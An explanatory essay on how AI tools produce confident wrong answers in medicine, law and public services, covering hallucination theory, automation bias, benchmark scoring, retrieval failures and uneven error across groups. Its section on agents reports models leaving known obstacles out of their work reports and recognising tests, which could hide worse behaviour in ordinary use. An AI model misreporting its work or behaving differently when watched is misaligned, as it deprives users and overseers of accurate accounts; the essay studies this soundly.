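# Wrong answers from AI tools in professional decisions: how they arise, why they are believed and who checks them

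## What counts as an authoritative-looking wrong answer

An authoritative-looking wrong answer is a false or skewed output from an AI tool that has features of expert work, such as fluent prose, an exact figure, a line of reasoning or a citation. Doctors, lawyers, consultants and civil servants meet such answers when they use AI tools for decision support, which means taking a fact, summary, prediction or recommendation from the tool and then making the decision themselves. Older decision-support software did one narrow job, such as warning of a dangerous prescription. Many newer tools run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and can write a reply to almost any question. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that these systems have become more reliable since early 2025 and make false statements less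 often. They add that mistakes remain common on complex tasks, and that people tend to trust confident-sounding output without examining it.

### One wrong number, from question to patient

Suppose a hospital doctor wants to prescribe a blood thinner for a patient with weak kidneys. The kidneys clear this drug from the body, so the doctor has to halve the dose if kidney function is below a certain level. The doctor asks an AI tool for that threshold. The tool gives a creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) of 30 millilitres a minute, explains the reason in two clear sentences and cites a national guideline by title, year and page. The guideline is real, but in this invented case its threshold is 50. The patient's clearance is 40, so a doctor who relied on the tool's answer would prescribe twice the correct dose.

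The model gives a wrong dose, and the doctor reads it. The answer is worded just as a correct one would be. The doctor types the figure into the patient's notes, and a colleague copies it onto the ward's prescribing sheet, where nobody can see that it came from an AI tool. Someone may or may not check the figure before a nurse gives the patient twice the right dose. Wrong answers in other professions go through the same five steps of answering, reading, recording, checking and acting, though not always at this speed or in this order. A doctor in a hurry may act before writing the notes, and lawyers may spend weeks drafting a brief before a judge rules on it.

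The errors a check catches depend on how far it goes. In an existence check, the doctor confirms that the cited guideline exists, and the answer passes. In a support check, the doctor opens the guideline to see whether it gives the tool's figure, and finds 50 instead of 30. In a completeness check, the doctor looks for anything important the answer left out. Suppose the same page warns against combining the blood thinner with a common antifungal medicine that this patient takes. A doctor who corrected the figure and stopped there could still harm the patient.

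Most professions use sign-off, in which a particular person takes responsibility for a document or decision. Here, the doctor signs the prescription. Designers of automated systems often rely on something similar, a "human in the loop", which Bengio and colleagues define as an arrangement where people review and approve actions before the system carries them out. A signature proves that somebody approved the decision, but that person may have signed without opening the guideline.

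The path also separates a tool's error from what people do with it. *Beware of botshit* (Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer, 2024) coined the word "botshit" for a chatbot's fabrication that a human uses uncritically. On this account, the wrong threshold on the screen is only a hazard until the doctor copies it unchecked into the notes, when it becomes botshit.

### Where the text comes from

In pre-training, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, developers expose a language model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. When the doctor types a question, the model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. This process produces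 the number 30, the explanation and the guideline's title, and it doesn't require the model to look the number up.

Language models often give correct answers because reliable information is common in their training text. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call the models "incidental truth tellers" for this reason. They expect the models to do well when a question has one clear answer that the training data repeat many times, and to have trouble when the answer is complex, disputed or liable to change. A question about a dose threshold that a committee revised last year is of the second kind.

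Developers can add retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to answer from and cite. A tool with retrieval could have been given the guideline's own page before it composed the reply. But the model still writes the answer and can misstate what the page says. In December 2023, Wachter and her co-authors asked Bing's chatbot why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted, although he never had been. The chatbot described a scandal that mixed up facts from a genuine *Financial Times* article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, and it linked to that article. That system is now old, but the example shows how an answer can pass an existence check and fail a support check.

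The tool could also have abstained, that is, said it did not know instead of answering. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that raters mark such replies down and so teach models to avoid them. He also distinguishes a model's internal confidence from its wording. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets exactly 35 right, its confidence matches its accuracy. But if it states all 50 answers as flat assertions, a reader cannot tell the 35 right answers from the 15 wrong ones.

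A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination, but writers disagree on how much the word covers. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects dozens of definitions from the research literature. One limits the term to answers that are convincing and completely made up, while another includes medical advice that departs from established guidelines. The wrong threshold is a hallucination under the wider definition but a doubtful case under the narrower one, because the guideline was real. Some critics would drop the word altogether. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that a term from human psychology encourages people to treat chatbots as minds and to misunderstand how they work. The objection is fair, but the word is now widely used, and the definition above does not imply that a model has a mind.

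An answer can mislead a professional without containing a hallucination. Wachter and colleagues propose the term "careless speech" for replies that a reader would reasonably take as factual but that have at least one of several defects. These include invented facts, missing context, missing signs of doubt, summaries that misstate their source, and reliance on a single school of thought where several exist. They consider the subtle cases, which only an expert would notice, more dangerous than the obvious ones. A reply that gave the correct threshold of 50 but left out the antifungal medicine would fit their definition even if every sentence in it were true.

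### Two things called bias

The word "bias" has two unrelated uses here, one for the tool and one for the person reading.

Bias in a tool is error that goes mostly in one direction or mostly affects one kind of case. Suppose the doctor's tool gets the thresholds of many drugs wrong. If half its figures are too high and half too low, the errors partly cancel across a hospital. But if nearly all are too low, doctors will halve doses too rarely, and patients with weak kidneys will repeatedly get too much medicine while other patients are unaffected. Gaps and slants in the training data can cause this kind of bias.

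Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, describe it as using the machine's cue instead of seeking out and weighing information. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that clinicians with this bias accept the guidance and stop looking for confirmation. It also covers a related habit called automation complacency. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been right, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over.

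That finding about usually reliable systems suggests that better models may reduce harm by less than they reduce errors. In an invented example, a tool gives 10 wrong answers in every 100, and doctors follow half of the wrong ones, which makes 5 bad decisions. Its successor gives 5 wrong answers in 100, but doctors have come to trust it and follow four out of five of those, which makes 4 bad decisions. The error rate has halved, but the harm has fallen by only a fifth. Experiments would have to show how far real professionals behave like this.

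Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, like the doctor who gives the full dose at a clearance of 40. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it, like the doctor who never thinks of the antifungal medicine. Despite its name, an error of commission can be a failure to act, if the person was following the tool's wrong advice. When Lyell and his co-authors tested medical students on simulated prescribing software, the error of commission was withholding a safe medicine after a false alarm.

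Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people followed bad advice after viewing all the information they needed to refute it, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing". Seniority does not seem to help much either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on automated aids, found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

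Most of this research concerned alarms, autopilots and other narrow aids, so applying it to language models requires some care. *Black Box Warning*, an article about chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, predicts that clinicians who use them will make errors of both omission and commission. Its example of an error of commission is a patient with HIV and a fungal infection who starts antiretroviral drugs too early. I think errors of omission may be harder to guard against with a chatbot.

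Prescribing software checks for a fixed list of dangers, so a hospital can find out what has been checked when no warning appears. A chatbot's answer isn't based on such a list, but well-organised writing makes it seem complete.

### Is an unintended error misinformation?

Many definitions of false information depend on intent, and nobody meant to mislead the doctor. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* page defines misinformation as false information that people share without meaning harm, and disinformation as false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm. By these definitions, the wrong threshold is misinformation. Two surveys of research on AI-generated content also classify this kind of error as misinformation. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) applies the term to false model output with no malicious intent behind it, and *Fake Artificial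 Intelligence Generated Contents (FAIGC)* (2024) treats "AI-generated misinformation" and "hallucination" as synonyms.

*New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025), an essay for the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, places hallucinations at the boundary of misinformation. It opens with a Google search summary from February 2025 that repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, though Google did not intend to deceive anyone. Hallucinations clearly count as misinformation under Shao's broad starting definition, which covers any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause. Shao treats them as a borderline case because of how they arise. Researchers usually explain human misinformation by motives, beliefs or gaps in someone's knowledge, but there is no believer behind a model's false sentence. It comes from flaws in the training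 data, an opaque training process and weak filtering afterwards, which Shao compares to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes happen to line up.

The essay's conclusion goes further and calls hallucination "technically and conceptually different from misinformation", which appears to contradict its own broad definition. The two are consistent if "misinformation" in the conclusion means only misinformation produced by people. On that reading, the essay's practical claim is that remedies such as fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy often assume a communicator with intentions, and may work poorly without one. Shao also suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone make hallucinations persuasive, but says that this still needs testing.

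Most writers reserve the term "disinformation" for deceit. EDMO's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), which compares European rules with those of very large online platforms, found that the dominant EU definitions require falsity, intentional spreading, potential harm to society and possible economic or political gain. The platforms were unwilling to consider intent. The philosopher Don Fallis draws the line slightly differently in *What Is Disinformation?* (2015), defining disinformation as misleading information whose function is to mislead, so that it is no accident when people believe something false. He contrasts this with the *Chicago Tribune*'s headline "Dewey Defeats Truman", an honest mistake that misinformed many readers about the 1948 election. The wrong threshold is likewise misinformation rather than disinformation.

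Philosophers still disagree about what counts as disinformation. *Disinformation as weaponised ignorance* compares Fallis's account with one that looks only at consequences, and finds fault with both. Fallis's account has difficulty with sources that have no intentions, such as language models. The consequence-based account risks condemning accurate, well-meant science whenever an audience responds to it by believing something false.

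The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, which falls between lying and honest error. DeVilling argues that language models fit this description without having any intentions, because their training rewards the impression of reliability and gives truth no weight. Wachter and colleagues disagree, pointing out that developers impose constraints that push models towards true statements, so truth has some influence on their output. Wachter and colleagues have the stronger argument, because developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics and coding with rewards for answers that a program can verify as correct. DeVilling's description fits training on human preferences better than training as a whole.

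When nobody intended to deceive, a professional can't detect the error by looking for a motive. Fallis observes that the clues to a lie differ from the clues that a speaker doesn't know the subject. A lawyer reading a hostile witness statement can ask who gains from it, but a doctor will find no motive behind the number 30 and has to compare it with the guideline. An innocent error can also become a deception later, without any change to the text. This would have happened if the colleague who copied the figure had learned that it was false and left it on the prescribing sheet to avoid embarrassment. Fallis also lists negligence, which is neither innocent nor deceitful, among the ordinary causes of misinformation. Even if nobody meant to mislead the patient, someone may have been negligent in not checking the figure.

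## How a model comes to give a confident wrong answer

A language model gives a confident wrong answer when it lacks a fact, or fails to use one it has, and writes something plausible instead of abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this behaviour to both stages of training. Pre-training leaves a model unreliable on facts that seldom appear in its training text. Post-training then tunes it towards tests that give no points for "I don't know", so it scores better by guessing.

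"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives examples from May 2025. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a title, a university and a year, and every title and year was wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but these wrong answers are typical in that they were specific and nothing marked them as guesses.

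### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough text can spell even uncommon words. It can't work out a person's birthday from patterns, so it has to have read the date, and one reading may not be enough to learn it reliably. Einstein's birthday appears in a great many documents, while an ordinary person's may appear in a single obituary.

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on a model's errors after pre-training from a hypothetical sorting task. The task uses a set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones chosen at random. A statement is sorted as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as false otherwise. They prove that the share of errors in the text the model writes is at least about twice the share of statements sorted wrongly.

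The factor of two comes from the two ways of sorting badly. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, it has given that statement too little probability, and most of the missing probability has gone to falsehoods, because they far outnumber truths. Each person, for example, has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the pile, so the sorting error for the whole pile is half the sum of the error rates in the two halves.

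For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the minimum error rate of a model that has had only pre-training is roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much of a population a sample had missed. If many items in a sample have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. A model asked about a birthday missing from its training text has hundreds of dates to choose from and no evidence for any of them.

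The exact theorem subtracts three corrections from that 20%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *w* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* is the model's calibration error, meaning how far its probabilities differ from actual frequencies. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays and a billion training examples, the two middle corrections together remove about one percentage point, which leaves 19% minus *δ*. Pre-training tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

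A model could escape the limit by being badly calibrated as an imitation of human text. For example, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. A doctor or lawyer would not mind its bad calibration. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their limit applies to models straight after pre-training, and developers can change a model's behaviour later.

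Professional work depends on many facts that seldom appear in print, such as the liability cap in one contract or the holding of a minor appeal court. These facts are usually less random than birthdays. For example, the kidney-function thresholds for blood thinners tend to be round numbers within a narrow range, so a model will guess one correctly more often than it would a birthday. Its wrong guesses will also be harder to spot.

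The theory defines truth narrowly, which matters for facts that change. It grew out of a framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to that work, explains that a "fact" in the framework is any statement in the source documents. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain. A model that repeated a kidney threshold from an outdated guideline would not be hallucinating in this sense, although the patient would still get the wrong dose. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the training text has no errors. They add that real training text has many, so real error rates may be higher than their limit.

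Rare facts are one cause of error, and a poor method is another. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Reasoning solved that problem without any new facts, but it can't supply a birthday that the model never learned.

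### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers put language models in the position of a student taking an exam, who may gain marks by guessing but gets none for leaving a question blank. They examined ten popular benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale on which "I don't know" could earn some credit, but possibly less than a reply containing a hallucination.

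A league table that counts only right answers can rank a model that guesses above one that abstains. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and know the same 70 answers. One abstains on the other 30, while the other guesses at all of them and gets 6 right. The guesser wins by 76 points to 70, although it has also given 24 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would drop to 52 and the cautious model would stay at 70.

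A suitable penalty can make abstention worthwhile at any chosen level of confidence. Let *t* be the level of confidence below which the model should abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

If a test gives one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, a model with confidence *p* in its answer can expect to score *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) by answering. This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when *p* > *t*. Without a penalty, *t* is zero and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

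The table applies the rule to a tool that is 60% sure of a drug threshold.

| Confidence needed before answering | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% level, but their formula gives 3.)

On an ordinary benchmark, the tool should state its threshold. If a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, it should abstain. The tool has the same information in both cases, and only the harm from an error differs. A model tuned on tests in the top row of the table will therefore answer too readily in work that belongs in the bottom row.

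Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in their instructions, as some human exams have done, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. They doubt that extra hallucination tests will help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. If the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every penalty level by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold for that penalty. Otherwise, its developers have to choose between making it more cautious and having it answer more questions, without knowing how heavily mistakes will be penalized.

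This part of the paper argues from incentives. It counts scoring rules but doesn't train the same model under two of them and compare the results. It also reprints OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. That fits the argument, although post-training also removes some errors, such as common misconceptions picked up from training text. DeVilling describes a second pressure in the same direction, complaining that human raters mark down admissions of ignorance.

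### Signals inside the model

A model that guesses may still contain information indicating that it should have abstained. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for that information in ten fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). One of its three question sets contained questions with no definite answer, and the other two included reading tasks in which the supplied text lacked something the model needed.

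Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible opening a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score for an opening that leads into an answer, such as "According to", and subtracted the highest score for one that leads into an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

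When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the unanswerable one had the lower margin about 81% of the time, averaged over all models and question sets. But the margin still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The researchers then traced the margin to particular components, typically about 5% of those in a model. Components in the earlier layers pushed the model towards an answer, and those in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly to reverse the result. Even when the researchers multiplied the later components' effect a thousandfold, the models answered unanswerable questions about as often as before. A small separate program that used the components' activity to choose between answering and abstaining was right 12.2 percentage points more often than choices based on the models'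 own margin. The improvement carried over to models of 27 to 35 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such errors are failures of control rather than of knowledge. That is a reasonable reading of their own tests, where the question or the supplied text often reveals the problem. It applies less well to the question about Kalai's birthday, where the model also lacks the fact. Still, it gives some reason to think that developers can make a model better at declining to answer without first teaching it everything it might be asked.

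### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise guessing. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the designers tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard.

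Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The models get no documents or search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second AI model marks the replies.

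Artificial Analysis reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one.

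When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* now ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

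Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must answer about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 21% that it answers wrongly, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. When the model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it abstains or gives a partly right one.

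Out of 100 questions, the model gives about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so roughly 13% of its definite answers are wrong, not 57%. The rate should be lower on everyday questions, because the test's designers chose difficult ones and the model had to answer from memory.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in its "Medium" setting, and another Gemini 4 model have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third with 8%. It can't store nearly as many facts as the leaders, which shows that a model can have a low rate without wide knowledge. To do so, it has to refrain from answering when it lacks the facts.

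A model can do well on accuracy and badly on restraint, or the reverse, because the two have different causes. Accuracy depends mostly on what the model has stored, and Jackson and colleagues' company found at the launch that larger models tended to know more. Restraint depends on how post-training taught the model to handle doubt. In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%.

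The hallucination rate can also stay high while a model improves, because it is a share of the questions the model misses, and a better model misses fewer. For example, a model might miss 42 questions in 100 and give wrong answers to 24 of those 42. If its successor misses 21 and gives wrong answers to 12, users see half as many wrong answers, but the hallucination rate is still 57%.

Which model a professional should prefer depends on how much harm an error would do. A hypothetical cautious model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4% would give 2 wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would score 48, compared with 67 for Claude Fable 5.2. With a penalty of 9 points, it would score 32, compared with −29. These scores assume that the answers stay the same, but a model told about the higher penalty might abstain more often. Models tested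 on AA-Omniscience are instructed to abstain when they aren't confident, but the instructions don't say how confident they should be, which Kalai and colleagues recommend specifying.

### What a hallucination rate counts

In other tests, the same phrase refers to different fractions. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) studied code that installs a package, a ready-made piece of software from a public registry. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Criminals can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code, which runs on the machine of anyone who follows the model's suggestion.

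Churilov gave five models from late 2025 and early 2026 about 40,000 programming questions each and looked up the package names in the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages that the models mentioned did not exist, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of replies included at least one such package. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate by mention and the lowest by reply, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. A buyer who didn't read the definitions could judge the same model best or worst, depending on the rate.

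All five models invented the same 104 package names, so asking a second model whether a package exists may not help. Looking the name up in the registry does. This existence check is unusually easy for software because a registry either lists a name or doesn't, but it can still give wrong results if the list is out of date. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct code as hallucinated for this reason, and the corrected rates are about a fifth lower.

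An invented package name, like the name of an invented court case or journal article, is plausible but refers to something that does not exist. The usual remedy is to give the model real documents to work from.

### Where retrieval fails

A tool with retrieval turns the user's question into a search query, searches a collection of documents, selects passages, writes an answer from them and adds citations. In principle, the model then does not need to remember rare facts. But an error at any of the five steps can still reach the user. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models with search.

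A model needs some knowledge of its own to search well. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with a poor sense of what it knows may search when it doesn't need to and answer from memory when it should search. It also has to understand the question well enough to write a useful query. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' launch post for the benchmark, gives the example of "MCP", which in software usually means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other programs. A model that expands it to "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. Medicine has many ambiguous abbreviations. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and a search on the wrong one can return guidance that is genuine and well written but irrelevant to the question.

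Even with a good query, the search may miss the right document. The hospital's collection may contain last year's guideline but not the revised one, or the search tool may fail. The model can then abstain or answer from memory. If it answers from memory without saying so, the doctor receives a guess from a tool she has been told looks things up. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, OpenAI's October 2026 safety update for two of its models, includes a test called "Broken Search Tool".

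A tool can also find the right document but give the model the wrong part of it. A guideline on blood thinners might have one table for patients with a clot and another for patients with an irregular heartbeat. If the tool passes on only the wrong table, the model gets a real threshold that doesn't apply to the patient. If it passes on a page with no threshold, the task resembles the one Nguyen and colleagues set with incomplete reading passages, where the model should abstain but often doesn't.

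A model that has the right passage can still misstate it. It may change a number, drop an exception or turn "may" into "must". Finally, the model has to attach each claim to a source. It can cite a document that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim, as the Bing chatbot did in its answer about Boris Johnson.

These failures also occur in products sold to professionals. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025), an early test of legal research tools, found that commercial tools with retrieval hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools dated from 2024, so those figures are a poor guide to what a law firm can buy now. The study's more lasting result is that supplying documents to the model reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them.

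A newer legal benchmark penalizes hallucination. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a test by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. It has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice. The current version checks each piece of finished work against the documents supplied for the task and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets all the other criteria. For this one kind of error, the benchmark is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, which was a mainstream test that penalizes plausible inventions more than it rewards them.

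### Misreading a contract

Tests of whole retrieval systems can't always show which step failed. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) isolated the writing step by giving each model an entire contract, so the model didn't need to retrieve anything. The study used 510 commercial contracts in which legal experts had marked 41 types of clause. Four models had to identify whether each type was present and, if so, extract its content, which produced 249,252 results over three runs. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the extracted clauses with the experts' annotations.

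The models were fairly good at detecting clauses. They were right about whether a clause was present in 86% to 89% of cases. But when they correctly found a clause, they got some of its content wrong 51% to 57% of the time. The kind of clause made a large difference:

| Type of claim | Example | Content wrong, across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | a cap on liability | 67–74% |
| Obligation or entitlement | a duty to compensate the buyer | 65–74% |
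| Factual | the governing law | 36–47% |
| Temporal | the date the contract ends | 29–35% |

A model can usually copy an expiry date from a single phrase, but a correct summary of an obligation has to include several parts. Yadav and Gurugubelli give the example of a supplier who must compensate a buyer for claims by third parties, except as another section provides, and only for products made before a certain date. A summary that leaves out the exception or the date still reads like a competent account of the clause, but it overstates the client's rights. Mistakes about a clause's scope made up 62% to 71% of the content errors. Other content errors left out a condition or added one that wasn't in the contract.

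The models also made different kinds of errors in detecting clauses. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% of the clauses that were present and reported 19.1% of those that were absent. Llama 3.3 70B missed 18.0% and reported 7.7%. A support check will catch an invented clause, but catching a missed one requires a completeness check of the whole contract. A lawyer may therefore need to check two tools differently even if their overall error rates are similar. The tools' content errors may also differ in direction.

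The AI judge marked a whole extraction wrong even if its scope was only slightly wrong, so a rate of 52% doesn't mean that the models made up half of the contract. The study also did not have human lawyers confirm every verdict. Only five of the 41 clause types were numeric and three were factual, so the safest comparison is between the 27 types of obligation and the six types of date. All four models are older than the current leaders. But the gap between obligations and dates was at least 35 percentage points in every model, so it is hard to attribute to a weakness in one of them.

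Yadav and Gurugubelli then had several AI roles argue over each extraction. A "Skeptic" asked questions suited to the type of clause. For a number, it asked whether the figure appeared word for word in the contract or whether the model had substituted a more common one. For an obligation, it asked whether the extraction included every exception. On 120 contracts, this method reduced invented clauses by 45% for a small open model. A human reviewer could ask the same questions, starting with the exceptions and figures and leaving the dates until last.

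### Gaps that the model does not report

As well as answering questions, newer systems can work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and hand over a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. A consultant might ask an agent to summarise the break clauses in 20 office leases, one of which won't open. An honest report would cover the other 19 and say which one was missing. If the agent instead presented its findings as a review of "the leases", the consultant could wrongly assume that it had reviewed all 20.

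OpenAI calls the failure to disclose such an obstacle "blocker deception" and has a section on it in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

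OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the models set a new standard for professional work. It also reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests the models can report obstacles when clearly instructed to, but a firm that uses them through other software may not benefit from those instructions.

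An agent that leaves a gap in its work unreported already has the information it needs to report it, unlike a model that guesses a birthday. If a file would not open, for example, the failed attempt is in the record of the agent's work. Training incentives may still contribute. If a grader rewards only a finished product, admitting that part of the task was impossible earns no credit, like answering "I don't know" on an exam. This would fit Kalai and colleagues' account, but their paper deals with wrong answers to questions and doesn't test agents.

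Mowshowitz is sceptical of the reassuring part of OpenAI's results. He expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when tested, it could leave out more obstacles in ordinary use than the tests suggest. The increase in omissions is harder to attribute to this effect, because a model that behaved better when tested would be expected to report the obstacles.

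Users can't be relied on to find these gaps. OpenAI's October update measures hallucinations partly through cases that users had flagged, but users can't flag an omission they haven't noticed. In the lease example, every sentence in the agent's summary could be true and every citation could lead to the right clause. The consultant would find the missing lease only by comparing the files she supplied with the files the agent had opened.

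## How bias makes errors systematic

An error rate shows how often a tool is wrong but not who gets the wrong answers. When errors are random, spot checks, second attempts and averaging limit the damage. They work much less well when a tool is biased, because its errors tend to go in the same direction or affect the same kind of case.

### Two tools with the same error rate

Suppose a council uses an AI tool to summarise the care needs of 1,000 older people, 100 of whom don't speak fluent English, and 5% of the summaries contain a serious mistake. If the tool were equally unreliable for everyone, it would make mistakes for 5% of each group. A biased tool could have the same overall error rate but make mistakes for 41 of the 100 people who don't speak fluent English (41%) and 9 of the 900 who do (1%).

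| | Evenly unreliable tool | Biased tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among the 900 fluent speakers | 45 | 9 |
| Mistakes among the other 100 people | 5 | 41 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 50 |
| Expected mistakes in 20 summaries chosen at random | 1 | 1 |
| Expected mistakes in 20 summaries from the smaller group | 1 | 8 |

A manager who picks 20 summaries at random and checks them thoroughly will find one mistake on average with either tool, and has about a 36% chance of finding none. Counting mistakes wouldn't distinguish the two tools even in a much larger random sample. The manager would have to record whose summaries were wrong, but a random 20 includes only two people from the smaller group on average, and about one sample in eight includes nobody from it.

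Checking 20 summaries from the smaller group would quickly expose the biased tool, but the manager has to suspect a bias related to language before drawing that sample. The same 1,000 people also differ by sex, age, ethnicity and illness, and a tool could be biased by any of these or a combination of them.

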